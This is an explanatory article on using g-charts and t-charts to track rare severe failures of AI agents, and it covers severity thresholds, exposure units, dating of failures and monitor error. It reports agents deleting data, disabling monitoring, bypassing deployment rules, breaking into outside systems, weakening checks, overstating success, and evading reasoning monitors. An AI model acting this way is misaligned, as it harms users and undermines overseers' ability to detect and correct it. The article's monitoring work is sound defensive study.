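# Charting rare severe errors with g-charts and t-charts, applied to AI agent failures

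## Why proportion charts fail when failures are rare

Statistical process control is a family of methods for monitoring a repeated process and telling real changes from ordinary variation. Its main tool is the control chart, a graph of a measurement over time with lines marking its normal range. Morais (2019), in *ARL-unbiased geometric control charts for high-yield processes*, traces the idea to a memorandum that the physicist Walter Shewhart wrote to his superiors at Bell Laboratories on 16 May 1924. Control charts began in manufacturing, and people now also use them in health care, finance and water monitoring.

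The g-chart and the t-chart are control charts for rare events. An ordinary control chart shows how many events occurred in each period. A g-chart shows the number of chances for an event between consecutive events, and a t-chart shows the time between them. Both suit the errors of AI agents, which are systems that use a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as a command line, a database or an email account. An agent may work well thousands of times and then delete a customer's data without authorisation. A *severe failure* is an agent error above a stated threshold of harm, such as that deletion. Operators want to know quickly when severe failures have become more frequent, and the standard chart of failure proportions is poorly suited to this.

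### How a control chart works

Each point on a control chart is a *plotted statistic*, such as the proportion of one day's tasks that ended in a severe failure. The *centre line* marks the mean of that statistic while the process is stable. The designer sets *control limits* above and below it so that almost all points fall between them as long as nothing has changed, according to *What are Control Charts?*, a handbook page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A point outside the limits is a *signal* to investigate.

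Investigators look for a *special cause*, meaning a specific change that someone can find, such as a new model version, a new permission, or a different kind of customer. Variation that the stable process itself produces is *common cause* variation. An agent with a constant failure rate will still have good and bad weeks, and nobody will find a specific change that explains the bad ones. A stable process can also perform badly. *Design, Use, and Performance of Statistical Control Charts for Clinical Process Improvement* (Benneyan, 2001) describes a hypothetical hospital where half of all medications cause an adverse event, month after month, and the process is still in statistical control.

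The usual control limits lie three standard deviations either side of the centre line. If the plotted statistic is normally distributed, 0.27% of the points from a stable process fall outside these limits. Each is a *false alarm*, a signal when the failure rate has not changed. The *average run length* is the average number of points plotted before a chart signals, and it equals 1/P if every point has the same probability P of signalling. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC* calculates this as 1/0.0027, or about 370 points between false alarms, for a stable normal process. After a real change, the run length should be as short as possible. Widening the limits lengthens the run length both with and without a real change, so three standard deviations is a compromise, and NIST describes the resulting false alarm risk as arbitrary.

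### A daily chart of an agent's failures

A hypothetical agent service performs 2,000 tasks a day. While it is stable, one task in 10,000 ends in a severe failure, so its *baseline rate* is p0 = 0.0001. The service averages 0.2 severe failures a day, or one every five days. The *shift factor*, θ, is the new failure rate divided by the baseline rate, so θ = 2 means that the severe failure rate has doubled.

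The numbers are made up, but the situation is familiar. OpenAI reported in its GPT-5.6 system card that in agentic coding tests the model went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, sometimes taking actions nobody had asked for, though the absolute rates stayed low. An operator would want a chart to catch this kind of rise in a small rate after a model update.

The standard tool is the *p-chart*, which plots the proportion of failures in each batch of n tasks. Its limits are

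p0 ± 3√(p0(1 − p0)/n).

With one point per day, n is 2,000. Multiplying the proportions by n converts them to numbers of failures. The centre line is then 0.2 failures, the standard deviation is about 0.45, and the upper limit is 0.2 + 1.34 = 1.54. Failures come in whole numbers, so the chart signals only when a day has two or more.

Chance alone produces such days fairly often. In a stable service, 81.9% of days have no severe failure, 16.4% have one, and 1.75% have two or more. Two failures are enough to trigger an alarm, so a false alarm comes about every 57 days, or six times a year. Under the bell curve, the upper limit should give one about every 741 days. The bell curve fits poorly because daily counts can't fall below zero and their distribution has a long right tail. In a milder example from NIST, with an average of 0.8 events per point, the chance of crossing the upper limit by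 luck is 0.009, when the designer wanted roughly 0.001. At 0.2 events per point, the chance is nearly double that of the NIST example.

Two severe failures in a day probably deserve an investigation, but they are weak evidence that the agent has got worse. If the rate of severe failures had doubled, 6.2% of days would have two or more, which makes such a day only about 3.5 times as likely as at the baseline rate. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC* gives a ratio of 10 as the rule of thumb for strong evidence.

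Analysts often supplement the limits with *runs rules*, which look for long stretches of points on one side of the centre, but these don't help much either when most counts are zero. *SPC Charts for Rare Events*, a textbook chapter on hospital data, gives the example of 2,193 births with 16 cases of oxygen deprivation, counted every two weeks. More than half of the counts are zero, so the median is also zero, and the runs rule detects one very long run that means nothing. The agent service would have the same problem, since its count is zero on four days in five.

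A p-chart's results also depend on an arbitrary choice, the number of tasks in each batch. Chan, Lin and colleagues (2002) point out in *Cumulative probability control charts for geometric and exponential process characteristics* that at low defect rates, whether a p-chart signals can depend more on the sample size than on the process. With 900 tasks per point, the upper limit for the agent service is 0.99 failures, so every severe failure triggers a signal. With 1,000 tasks per point, the limit is 1.05, so a signal takes at least two failures in the same batch, and the average time between false alarms rises from 5 days to 107.

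The lower limit doesn't work either. It comes to 0.2 − 1.34 = −1.14 failures, and since there cannot be fewer than zero failures, it is conventionally set to zero. No point can fall below zero, so no single point can signal an improvement. An operator who adds a new safeguard cannot tell from the limits whether it worked.

### Why longer periods do not rescue the p-chart

The obvious remedy is to wait longer before plotting each point. More tasks per point means more failures per point, a more symmetrical distribution, and eventually a lower limit above zero. The number of tasks this takes follows from the formula for the limits. The lower limit is positive when

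p0 > 3√(p0(1 − p0)/n),

and squaring both sides and rearranging gives

n > 9(1 − p0)/p0.

At the baseline rate, that is 89,991 tasks, or 45 days of work for each point on the chart. A less strict rule from Benneyan, which only limits the share of points at zero to 5%, still requires about 30,000 tasks per point for the agent service, or 15 days.

The table shows how the chart behaves as the period grows. The times to detect a doubling are for a change that happens at the start of a period.

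| Tasks per point | Period | Upper limit (failures) | Failures needed for a signal | Average time between false alarms of worsening | Average time to a signal after failures double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 11 hours | 0.99 | 1 | 5 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 12 hours | 1.05 | 2 | 107 days | 29 days |
| 2,000 | 1 day | 1.54 | 2 | 57 days | 16 days |
| 14,000 | 1 week | 4.95 | 5 | 16 months | 46 days |
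| 60,000 | 30 days | 13.3 | 14 | 23 years | 94 days |
| 90,000 | 45 days | just under 18 | 18 | 23 years | 85 days |

The progression is uneven because the threshold moves in whole failures, but the tradeoff between false alarms and delay is clear. With monthly points, false alarms almost disappear, but a doubling of severe failures goes unsignalled for about three months. Some of that delay comes with reducing false alarms on any chart. The rest comes from waiting for the period to end before plotting a point. Suppose a bad update on the first day of a 45-day period makes severe failures ten times as frequent, raising them to two a day. The eighteenth failure, enough for a signal, arrives around day 9, but the chart gets its next point on day 45, after about 90 severe failures.

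A change in the middle of a period is even harder to detect, because the point averages old and new behaviour. If failures double halfway through a 45-day period, the expected count for that period is 13.5. The chance of reaching 18 is then about 14%, compared with 53% for a period entirely after the change.

Even a positive lower limit helps little. At 90,000 tasks per point, the limit is barely above zero, so only a period with no severe failures falls below it. If a safeguard halved the failure rate, such a 45-day period would occur about once in 90 periods, or once in eleven years. The minimum number of tasks per point also grows as the agent improves. At one failure in 20,000 tasks, it is about 180,000, or 90 days. Benneyan calls this need for more data as a process improves an ironic dilemma. The same article calls for at least 25 to 35 points before anyone concludes that a process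 is stable. At 45 days per point, that takes between three and four and a half years, and an agent service is unlikely to keep the same model, prompts and tools for that long.

### Plotting the gap instead

A p-chart discards most of what an operator knows about rare failures. On a daily chart, two severe failures at 11 p.m. and 1 a.m. fall on different days and raise no alarm, while two at 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. fall on the same day and raise one, although they are six times as far apart. The chart should show how close together failures are, so it is natural to plot the *gap*, which is the number of tasks, or the time, from one severe failure to the next. Each failure then adds one point, and the operator doesn't have to choose periods or plot those with no failures.

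To judge whether a gap is unusually short, one needs to know what gaps a stable service produces. Two assumptions settle this. Every task has the same probability p of ending in a severe failure, and the outcome of one task has no influence on the others. (In agent work both can be false.) Count the tasks after one failure up to and including the next. A gap of exactly g tasks then means g − 1 tasks without a severe failure followed by one with, and because the tasks are independent the probabilities multiply:

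P(gap = g) = (1 − p)^(g−1) · p, for g = 1, 2, 3, …

This is the *geometric distribution*. A gap longer than g tasks means simply that g tasks in a row went by without a severe failure:

P(gap > g) = (1 − p)^g.

Adding up these last probabilities for g = 0, 1, 2 and so on gives the mean gap, 1/p, which is 10,000 tasks for the agent service. Some authors, including Morais, count only the good items between two bad ones, which makes every gap one smaller and starts the scale at zero. At one failure in 10,000 the difference is negligible, though it changes the formulas slightly.

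If the operator records clock time instead of tasks, the continuous counterpart is the *exponential distribution*. Cut time into very short slices of length d, and let each slice contain a severe failure with probability λd, where λ is the failure rate per day. The chance of getting through t days without one is (1 − λd)^(t/d). As the slices shrink, this approaches

P(gap > t) = e^(−λt),

with a mean of 1/λ. The agent service has λ = 0.2, so its mean gap is five days. For rare failures and a steady workload the two distributions are practically the same curve. The chance that a gap exceeds its mean is 0.3679 to four decimal places under either.

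The most common gap between severe failures is the shortest possible one, a failure on the very next task, and each longer gap is slightly less likely than the one before. Any exact length is rare, so it is easier to group gaps by day, at 2,000 tasks a day. About 18% of gaps end within 2,000 tasks of the last failure, about 15% end within the 2,000 after that, and the share keeps falling. The median gap is 6,931 tasks, or three and a half days, and 63% of gaps are shorter than the mean because a few very long ones pull the mean up. One gap in twenty is under about 500 tasks, or six hours of work, and one in twenty is over 30,000, or fifteen days. An operator may therefore see two severe failures in one afternoon and then none for two weeks even though the service has not changed.

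A long run without a failure doesn't make the next one more likely. If each task fails independently with probability p = 1/10,000, then after 20,000 tasks without a failure, the chance of getting through another 10,000 is still (1 − p)^10,000, about 37%, the same as it was at the first task.

This skewness means that three-standard-deviation limits fail for gaps too. The standard deviation of a geometric gap is almost as large as its mean, so the lower limit comes out near −20,000 tasks and is again set to zero. Short gaps are the sign of worsening, but no gap can fall below zero. Morais simulated the problem for a process that bonds wires in integrated circuits, at the same rate of one in 10,000. The first 50 gaps came from the stable process and the next 20 from one with twice the defect rate. The chart gave one false alarm and one signal after the change, but that signal came from an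 unusually long gap of 55,600 items, above the upper limit of 39,997, even though the defect rate had doubled. A g-chart for detecting worsening therefore needs limits calculated from the geometric probabilities.

An apparent disagreement over what gap charts are good for comes from different control limits. *SPC Charts for Rare Events*, a textbook chapter, recommends the g-chart mainly for detecting improvement and the p-chart for detecting deterioration. It uses three-standard-deviation limits, with the lower one at zero. Benneyan holds that for rare events gap charts beat conventional ones in both directions, but the claim about rising rates explicitly assumes probability limits. Even with those limits, a gap chart detects a worsening agent more slowly than Benneyan's claim suggests.

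A fair comparison of a gap chart with a p-chart uses the average number of tasks before a signal, called the *opportunities to signal*. Woodall (2006), in *The Use of Control Charts in Health-Care and Public-Health Surveillance*, notes that when a chart gains a point only at each failure, the number of points before a signal no longer measures how long the signal took. An average run length of 370 points is one year on a daily p-chart, but on a gap chart at the baseline failure rate it is 3.7 million tasks, or five years.

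### Where the method comes from

Medical statisticians seem to have been the first to track the gaps between failures. Woodall describes a method Chen proposed in 1978 to detect a rise in birth defects, which counts the births between successive malformations of a given type and raises an alarm if several counts in a row fall below a fixed number. In manufacturing, Morais traces the gap chart to Thomas Calvin of IBM. In *Quality Control Techniques for "Zero Defects"* (1983), Calvin argued that ordinary charts convey little when defects are close to zero, and suggested plotting the number of good items between defects on a logarithmic scale. T. N. Goh developed the idea for very high-yield processes in 1987. Chan and colleagues give the example of a chip plant's wire-bonding line with one defective joint in 10,000, the same rate as the invented agent service.

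Kaminsky, Benneyan, Davis and Burke published control charts for the geometric distribution in 1992. In 1994 Nelson suggested raising each gap between failures to a power of about 0.28, which makes the results roughly normal, and then using an ordinary chart. McCool and Joyner-Motley (1998), in *Control charts applicable when the fraction nonconforming is small*, calculated the run lengths for Nelson's method and found that it protects poorly against worsening quality. By 2001 Benneyan was recommending g-charts to hospitals for tracking surgeries between infections, patients between complications and days between needle-stick injuries, particularly where the event rate is below one in a hundred.

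Geometric charts were slow to catch on. Woodall observed in 2006 that the popular textbooks and the statistics package MINITAB still left them out. Charts of the time between events are now common for high-reliability processes, and *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) gives the same reason for using them as Calvin did, that conventional charts may miss rare but critical events. Recent work has also examined the assumptions behind these charts. *Dynamic Risk-Adjusted Monitoring of Time Between Events* (2025), a study of pipeline accidents, drops the assumption of a constant failure rate because a system that people keep repairing is unlikely to have one.

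## Defining a severe failure and counting the chances for one

Before plotting the gaps between failures, an operator has to decide which agent errors count as severe failures, what counts as a chance for one, and what date to give each failure. Changing just the severity threshold or the unit used to count chances can change the measured failure rate by far more than the doubling that the chart should detect.

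### The severity threshold

To use a gap chart, the operator has to classify every task as a severe failure or not. Agent errors vary in severity, so the operator has to pick a cut-off on some scale. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI grades the misbehaviour of its coding agents from 0 to 4. Most of it is minor, such as an agent claiming more success than it had. Level 3 covers behaviour that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", such as deleting cloud data without asking, disabling a monitoring system, or uploading credentials to an unapproved service. Level 4 applies only when the behaviour is part of a broader misaligned plan.

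The severity level chosen as the threshold determines which kind of chart is suitable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports flag rates for a newer model on 54,218 simulated coding tasks. A monitor, which is a language model that reads and grades an agent's reasoning and actions, flagged 13.62% of the tasks at level 1 or 2, 0.063% at level 3 or above, and none at level 4. With the threshold at level 1, an ordinary p-chart has a positive lower limit with fewer than 60 tasks per point, so a gap chart is unnecessary. With the threshold at level 4, a gap chart would have no points. Level 3 suits a gap chart because flags occur about once in 1,600 tasks, and a p-chart would need about 14,300 tasks per point to have a positive lower limit.

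Level 3 depends on what a user would object to, so the damage can be small. In one Astra case at this level, the model took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it edited a deployment script to get around a rule that only the main branch could go into production. OpenAI mentions no lost data in either case, so an operator who mainly fears irreversible loss would leave both off the chart. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead grades failures by damage: none, only lost effort or trust, easily reversed damage to a system, and damage that is hard to reverse.

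Some researchers weight failures by severity instead of setting a cutoff. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule violation a weight of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1.0 for high. Weights work for an average, but there is no obvious way to use them on a chart of the gaps between failures. They also make four low-severity violations equal to one high-severity violation, such as a deleted database. The paper leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% could still average well.

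Wherever the threshold lies, many more errors fall just below it than above it, so small changes in grading have large effects on the count. Astra's level 1 and 2 flags covered about 7,400 tasks, against 34 tasks at level 3 or above. If a slightly stricter grader moved 1% of the lower group up to level 3, the count would rise from 34 to 108 with no change in the agent. Graders disagree by more than that. In a sample of 100 episodes that Tang and colleagues checked, two human experts gave the same damage grade 71% of the time, and the language model that graded the full set matched the experts' agreed answer 64% of the time. A written rule with borderline examples helps, as does a second reader for cases near the threshold. The rule should also specify whether attempts blocked by a safeguard count as failures or near misses.

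The rule for what counts as a severe failure has to stay the same once the chart is running. OpenAI warns that the severity levels in the GPT-5.6 card are "similar but not directly comparable" with those in earlier cards, and by the Astra card it had gone from tracking 6 categories of misbehaviour to 11. A chart that combined the counts from successive cards would therefore mix changes in the scale with changes in the models. OpenAI avoided this problem in its own comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra by running both on the same tasks and grading them with the same monitor. An operator who has to change the rule can similarly use the new one to regrade the stored transcripts behind the points already on the chart.

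### The opportunity

An *opportunity* is one chance for a severe failure to occur. By default it is one agent task, but an operator can also count sessions, tool calls (single actions such as running a command or querying a database) or hours. The choice hardly matters while the work stays the same, but it becomes very important when tasks grow longer, which tends to happen as agents improve and people trust them with bigger jobs.

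Suppose the agent service's average task takes 20 tool calls, and every call carries the same small risk h. A task of k calls then ends in a severe failure with probability

1 − (1 − h)^k ≈ kh.

At the baseline rate of 0.0001 failures per task, h, the failure rate per tool call, is 0.000005, or one failure in 200,000 calls. Suppose customers start handing over jobs twice as long, with 40 calls each. The failure rate per task doubles, so the mean gap between failures falls from 10,000 tasks to 5,000, but it is still 200,000 when measured in tool calls. The chart based on tasks correctly shows that the customer's risk per job has doubled, and the chart based on calls correctly shows no sign that the model has become more error-prone.

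The number of tool calls also depends on how an agent groups its commands. If a new model puts several commands into one script, it does the same work with the same risk in fewer calls, so there are fewer calls between failures. The table shows how the mean gap responds to several changes that don't alter the risk of a given piece of work. An agent-hour is an hour that one agent spends working.

| Change | Gap in sessions | Gap in tasks | Gap in tool calls | Gap in agent-hours | Gap in calendar days |
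|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each task involves twice as much work | halves | halves | same | same | halves |
| Users put twice as many tasks into each session | halves | same | same | same | same |
| The model does the same work in half as many calls | same | same | halves | same | same |
| The model does the same work in half the time | same | same | same | halves | same |
| Twice as many tasks arrive each day | same | same | same | same | halves |

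Aviation measures exposure in flight hours, and Rabanser and colleagues cite the US target of one catastrophic error per billion hours. A flight hour is roughly the same amount of exposure from one year to the next, but an hour of agent work is not, because each new model runs at a different speed.

The choice of unit can change a comparison. Tang and colleagues compared agents inside code editors with agents that developers run from a command line. Developers pushed back on something the agent had done 0.132 times per turn in the editors and 0.051 times per turn on the command line, a ratio of 2.6. But command-line sessions are longer, with a median of five user turns compared with three in the editors. Multiplying each rate by the median length gives roughly 0.40 pushbacks per editor session and 0.26 per command-line session, a ratio of about 1.5.

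A task should also count as an opportunity only if the failure could happen in it. An agent with read-only access, for example, cannot delete a customer's data. Suppose half of the service's tasks are read-only and the other half fail at a rate of 0.0002, which gives the overall rate of 0.0001. If the read-only share drops to a fifth, the overall rate rises to 0.00016, although no kind of task has become riskier. Counting only tasks with write access avoids this. OpenAI similarly included only tasks with at least one tool call in its simulation.

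For most services, the task is a sensible default unit for counting chances, because customers ask for tasks and tasks are easy to log. Tool calls and agent-hours are worth recording too, so that if the gaps between failures shrink, an investigator can check whether larger tasks are the reason.

### When the failure happened

Severe failures are often discovered late. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic had found these incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan had missed a set of transcripts from other runs that also had internet access. In August it found a fourth incident in that set, which dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of an older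 model. A chart ordered by date of discovery would place the fourth incident right after the other three, making it look like part of a worsening trend, while a chart ordered by date of occurrence would place it in January.

The same thing can happen on the agent service's chart. Say severe failures happen on days 10, 15, 20 and 25, five days apart, but the one on day 15 is only discovered on day 26, when a customer notices that some files are missing. A chart by date of discovery has failures on days 10, 20, 25 and 26. The gaps are ten days, five days and one day, so the service seems to be getting worse. An audit that found three old failures in one afternoon would distort the chart even more, because the gaps between them would be almost zero.

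A chart should therefore order failures by when they happened, and the operator has to revise it as earlier failures are discovered. When the day-15 failure is discovered on day 26, the ten-day gap between days 10 and 20 splits into two gaps of five. The latest part of the chart is always provisional and tends to look too good, because some recent failures are still undiscovered. If half of all severe failures take more than a week to surface, the chart will be missing at least half of the last week's failures. Recording when each failure happened and when it was discovered shows how long discovery usually takes, and so how much of the chart to treat as provisional. A late discovery can also create a very short gap months in the past, which is still worth investigating because its cause may still be in place.

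Long tasks make failures slightly harder to date. Anthropic's incidents took place in runs of 10 to 34 hours of active work, and such a run can start more than a day before the harm. The natural date for the failure is the time of the harmful action. Where many agents work in parallel, the operator can measure the gap as the number of tasks that finished between one harmful action and the next. It can also be unclear what counts as one failure. Four separate runs of one model attacked the same company. Anthropic called this one incident, but a chart that counts each task separately would show four failures close together.

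### Published failure rates

Several organisations have published counts of agent misbehaviour along with the number of sessions, tasks or transcripts they examined. The rates range from about one in 50 to one in 69 million.

| What the count covers | Examined | Severe cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe evasion of checks, real coding sessions | about 8,600 sessions | 1.9% | one in 53 |
| Severe overstatement of success, same sessions | about 8,600 sessions | 1.8% | one in 56 |
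| Flags at level 3 or above, GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 54,218 simulated tasks | 73 | one in 743 |
| Flags at level 3 or above, GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 54,218 simulated tasks | 34 | one in 1,595 |
| Damage that is hard to reverse (Tang and colleagues) | 20,574 sessions | 11 | one in 1,870 |
| Unauthorised access to outside systems (Anthropic) | about 481 million transcripts | 7 runs | one in 69 million |

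The 8,600 sessions come from the public dataset SWE-chat and from the researchers' own use of coding agents. A language model judged each session for two behaviours: weakening a check on the agent's own work without permission, and describing the work to the user more favourably than the evidence supported. A second model then argued against every severe verdict. A case counted as severe if it had serious consequences or the conduct was blatant. One agent invented a dozen product decisions and recorded them as its user's. This counted as severe even though the user noticed and the agent undid it.

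Tang and colleagues used 5,785 sessions from the same SWE-chat dataset and 14,789 others that developers had posted on GitHub. A language model searched the sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back. A second pass threw out 46% of these findings for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. Human reviewers checked a sample of those and judged 93% to be genuine. Only 11 of the 16,118 episodes did damage that was hard to reverse, such as rewriting a project's history or deleting uncommitted work.

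For the Codex figures, OpenAI used deployment simulation to replay past tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Each model wrote a new final turn for every task, and the monitor graded only that turn, so the count would miss a severe action earlier in the task. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts of tests, training runs and other work. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. Claude found the four known incidents and nothing else as severe.

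Much of the spread comes from the choice of threshold. Tang and colleagues counted 11 cases of lasting damage. If they had counted all damage to a system, including damage that was easy to reverse, they would have had 1,372 cases, or one for every 15 sessions. The 8,600-session count uses some of the same data, but its rate of severe evasion is about 36 times their rate of lasting damage, mostly because an agent can blatantly evade a check without breaking anything.

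The denominator matters even more for Anthropic's figure. Very few of the 481 million transcripts recorded a model trying to hack something with the internet open by mistake, so this failure could not have happened in nearly all of them. The original scan covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic thought the model could have reached the internet during a cybersecurity test. It found three incidents involving six runs, or one run in 23,500. Adding one run and 481 million mostly irrelevant transcripts makes the same behaviour look about 2,900 times rarer. Neither figure estimates how often Claude would break into a system in ordinary use, where nobody has told it to attack anything.

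The 8,600 sessions have the opposite problem, because a few unusual users can supply many of the chances. Many sessions had no check to evade. One user's sessions, which included detailed review rules, produced almost half of the severe evasion cases.

An operator therefore shouldn't use any of these rates as a baseline for another service. They are more useful as examples of what to record: the threshold, the unit, which tasks were eligible, and who or what looked for failures.

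Many other reports of agent failures give no denominator. One example is *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by METR, which evaluates AI models. It lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. Eighteen come from METR's own capability tests, 24 from public documents and two from anonymous companies. METR grades each case on how far the agent overreached and how much it deceived.

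These 44 incidents can't be charted by the number of tasks between them, because nobody knows that number. Charting the days between them would be no better. Thirteen come from a single Anthropic system card and so share a publication date, and how quickly the list grows depends on how hard people search and how much companies disclose. METR picked its 18 test cases as the most interesting from more than 100 instances of cheating, and it says it can't rule out much worse incidents that companies failed to report or catch. The catalogue is still a good source of borderline examples for a severity rule.

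### Missed failures and false flags

All these rates count detected failures, and so will any operator's chart. Let c be the share of severe failures that the monitor catches, and let f be the probability that it flags a task that had none. If the true failure rate is p, the rate of flags is

cp + f(1 − p).

If c and f stay constant and the tasks are independent, the gaps between flags still follow a geometric distribution, with the flag rate in place of p.

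Manufacturers have had the same problem with faulty inspection. Cumulative count of conforming charts are g-charts under another name. *Optimal control limits for cumulative count of conforming charts* (2003) notes that their users generally assume error-free inspection, and derives limits for when inspection makes errors. It also shows that such a chart can at first take longer to raise an alarm as the process gets worse, so the limits need care even after they account for inspection errors. *A New p-Control Chart with Measurement Error Correction* (2022) handles the same problem for proportions by converting the true baseline rate into the apparent one before setting limits. The conversion requires the error probabilities, which people seldom know, so the paper tries a range of values.

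The table applies the formula to the agent service.

| Situation | True failures per 10,000 tasks | Flags per 10,000 tasks | Mean gap between flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, perfect monitor | 1 | 1 | 5 days |
| Stable, monitor catches 40% | 1 | 0.4 | 12.5 days |
| Stable, monitor catches 80% | 1 | 0.8 | 6.3 days |
| Stable, catches all, one false flag per 10,000 clean tasks | 1 | 2 | 2.5 days |
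| Failures double, same false flags | 2 | 3 | 1.7 days |
| Failures double while the share caught falls from 80% to 40% | 2 | 0.8 | 6.3 days |

If true failures occur in one task in 10,000, and a monitor catches them all but also wrongly flags one clean task in 10,000, half of its flags are false. These false flags make the chart less sensitive to changes in the failure rate. When real failures double, flags rise only from 2 to 3 per 10,000 tasks, a shift factor of 1.5 instead of 2. When failures rise tenfold, flags rise only 5.5 times.

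Control limits calculated from one event rate don't fit gaps between events that occur at a different rate. In the stable service, one gap in twenty between true failures is shorter than about 500 tasks. If an operator uses that threshold to identify unusually short gaps but plots flags from the monitor with false positives, almost one gap in ten will fall below it. With a monitor that catches 40% of failures and raises no false flags, one gap in fifty will.

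False flags are the easier problem because a person can check them. Even if half the flags were false, the service would produce fewer than three a week, so someone could read each flagged transcript and plot only the confirmed failures. Checking every flag is practical because severe failures are rare, but a monitor that flagged 1% of clean tasks would leave that person with 20 transcripts a day to read.

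Missed failures leave no record to check. If the monitor catches a steady 40% of failures, points arrive 2.5 times less often and the chart is slower to show a change, but a doubling of the failure rate still appears as a doubling. If an upgrade raises the monitor's share from 40% to 80%, the flags double, and the chart looks the same as it would for an agent failing twice as often. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra announced that the company was extending its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use of the model with tools. A count of detected failures in external use would probably have jumped at that point regardless of how the model behaved.

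The chart can also miss a real rise in failures, which is more dangerous. In the last row of the table, a new model fails twice as often but the monitor catches half as large a share of its failures, so the chart does not move. A model update could plausibly cause both changes at once. OpenAI found that telling GPT-6 Astra that its reasoning was being monitored could make it write down much less of that reasoning, which sometimes let it evade monitors that read only the reasoning. Anthropic ran its new offline monitors on the transcripts of its own incidents, and they missed the one that worried Anthropic most, in which a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, so the monitor graded its actions as harmless.

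An operator cannot separate a change in c from a change in p using the flags alone, because the chart reflects only their product, so the operator needs other evidence about c. Reading a random sample of unflagged tasks is impractical at these rates. If the monitor catches 80% of failures, it misses two in every 100,000 tasks, and an auditor would have to read 50,000 transcripts to expect to find one. Customer complaints offer a rough check. If customers report five severe failures in a quarter and the monitor had already flagged four of them, that suggests c is around 80%. This is probably an overestimate, because customers are likely to notice the conspicuous failures, which the monitor is also more likely to catch.

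The most practical check is to plant known severe failures, either invented or taken from past incidents, and count how many the monitor flags. OpenAI uses synthetic cases this way to validate its monitor at level 4, which it has never seen in real use. A planted set gives only a coarse estimate. If the monitor flags 40 out of 50, the 95% confidence interval for c runs from about 67% to 89%, which is narrow enough to detect a fall from 80% to 40% but not a fall to 75%. The planted cases should also include failures by the new model, in its own style of reasoning, since a monitor may do well on an old model's failures and badly on a new one's. The operator can rerun the set whenever the model or monitor changes to see whether the old and new points belong on the same chart.

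## Drawing a g-chart and a t-chart

Once an operator has defined a severe failure and an opportunity and decided how to date each failure, drawing the chart takes only a little arithmetic, but placing the control limits is difficult. Two common methods put the lower limit at zero, or so close to it that severe failures could become several times more frequent without a point ever crossing it. The calculations below assume the agent service has a known baseline rate of p0 = 0.0001. In practice the operator has to estimate this rate, usually from few failures.

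### Counting the gaps

The operator numbers the eligible tasks in order, marks those that ended in a severe failure, and subtracts each failure's number from the next one's. If tasks 18,455 and 21,300 fail, the gap is 2,845. The operator then plots each gap as one point, in order of occurrence.

This subtraction counts the failing task at the end of each gap, but many guides leave that task out. The limits must use the same convention as the gaps, and the two conventions are easy to mix up. *Control chart for geometrically distributed data based on Bayesian fast double bootstrap* (Matdoan, Mashuri and Ahsan, 2025) subtracts one from the upper limit in one place and from the lower limit in another. A difference of one task can matter for a lower limit, which may be only two or three tasks when failures are less rare.

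### Three-sigma limits

The usual g-chart formula sets the limits at

x̄ ± 3√(x̄(x̄ + 1)),

where x̄ is the mean number of tasks between failures, leaving out the failing ones. The square root is the standard deviation of a geometric distribution. (If the gap includes the failing task, the standard deviation is √(x̄(x̄ − 1)).) For the agent service, x̄ is 9,999 and the standard deviation is 9,999.5, so the upper limit is about 40,000 tasks, or 20 days without a severe failure.

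The g-chart's lower limit cannot detect worsening because it is always below zero. More data does not change this, because √(x̄(x̄ + 1)) is always larger than x̄.

The upper limit is too low. A stable service goes 40,000 tasks without a failure with probability

(1 − 0.0001)^40,000 ≈ e^(−4) ≈ 0.018,

so about 1.8% of its gaps exceed the limit, compared with the 0.135% that a bell curve would give. That is one gap in 55, or a false signal of improvement about every nine months. An operator who had recently added a safeguard might well give it the credit. The problem is the same at any low failure rate, since the upper limit is always about four times the mean gap.

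### Probability limits

The alternative is to choose the false alarm risk and work out where the limit has to go. Let α be the share of a stable service's gaps that the operator is willing to see beyond a limit. The geometric distribution gives

P(gap ≤ L) = 1 − (1 − p0)^L.

Setting this equal to α and taking logarithms gives the lower limit:

L = ln(1 − α)/ln(1 − p0).

For the upper limit U, the condition is that (1 − p0)^U = α, which gives

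U = ln(α)/ln(1 − p0).

With α = 0.005 on each side, L is 50.1 and U is 52,980. The chart signals worsening when a gap is 50 tasks or fewer, which means two severe failures within about 36 minutes of each other. It signals improvement after 26.5 days without a severe failure.

For small α, the lower limit is roughly α/p0, or α times the mean gap, so it is a tiny fraction of the mean unless the operator accepts many false alarms. At α = 0.005, a stable service gives a false alarm of worsening once in 200 gaps, or about every 1,000 days. Raising α to 0.05 raises the limit to 512 tasks but produces a false alarm about every 100 days. The upper and lower limits can use different values of α, so an operator who mainly fears worsening can allow more false alarms at the lower limit.

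A g-chart can't always have a lower limit. The shortest gap, a failure on the very next task, has probability p0. If p0 is 0.01 and α is 0.005, even that gap is too common to count as a signal.

The table applies both kinds of limits to an invented stretch of the agent service's history.

| Failure | Task number | Gap | Three-sigma limits | Probability limits (α = 0.005 on each side) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
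| 1 | 6,210 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 18,455 | 12,245 | no signal | no signal |
| 3 | 21,300 | 2,845 | no signal | no signal |
| 4 | 25,871 | 4,571 | no signal | no signal |
| 5 | 67,402 | 41,531 | improvement | no signal |
| 6 | 69,950 | 2,548 | no signal | no signal |
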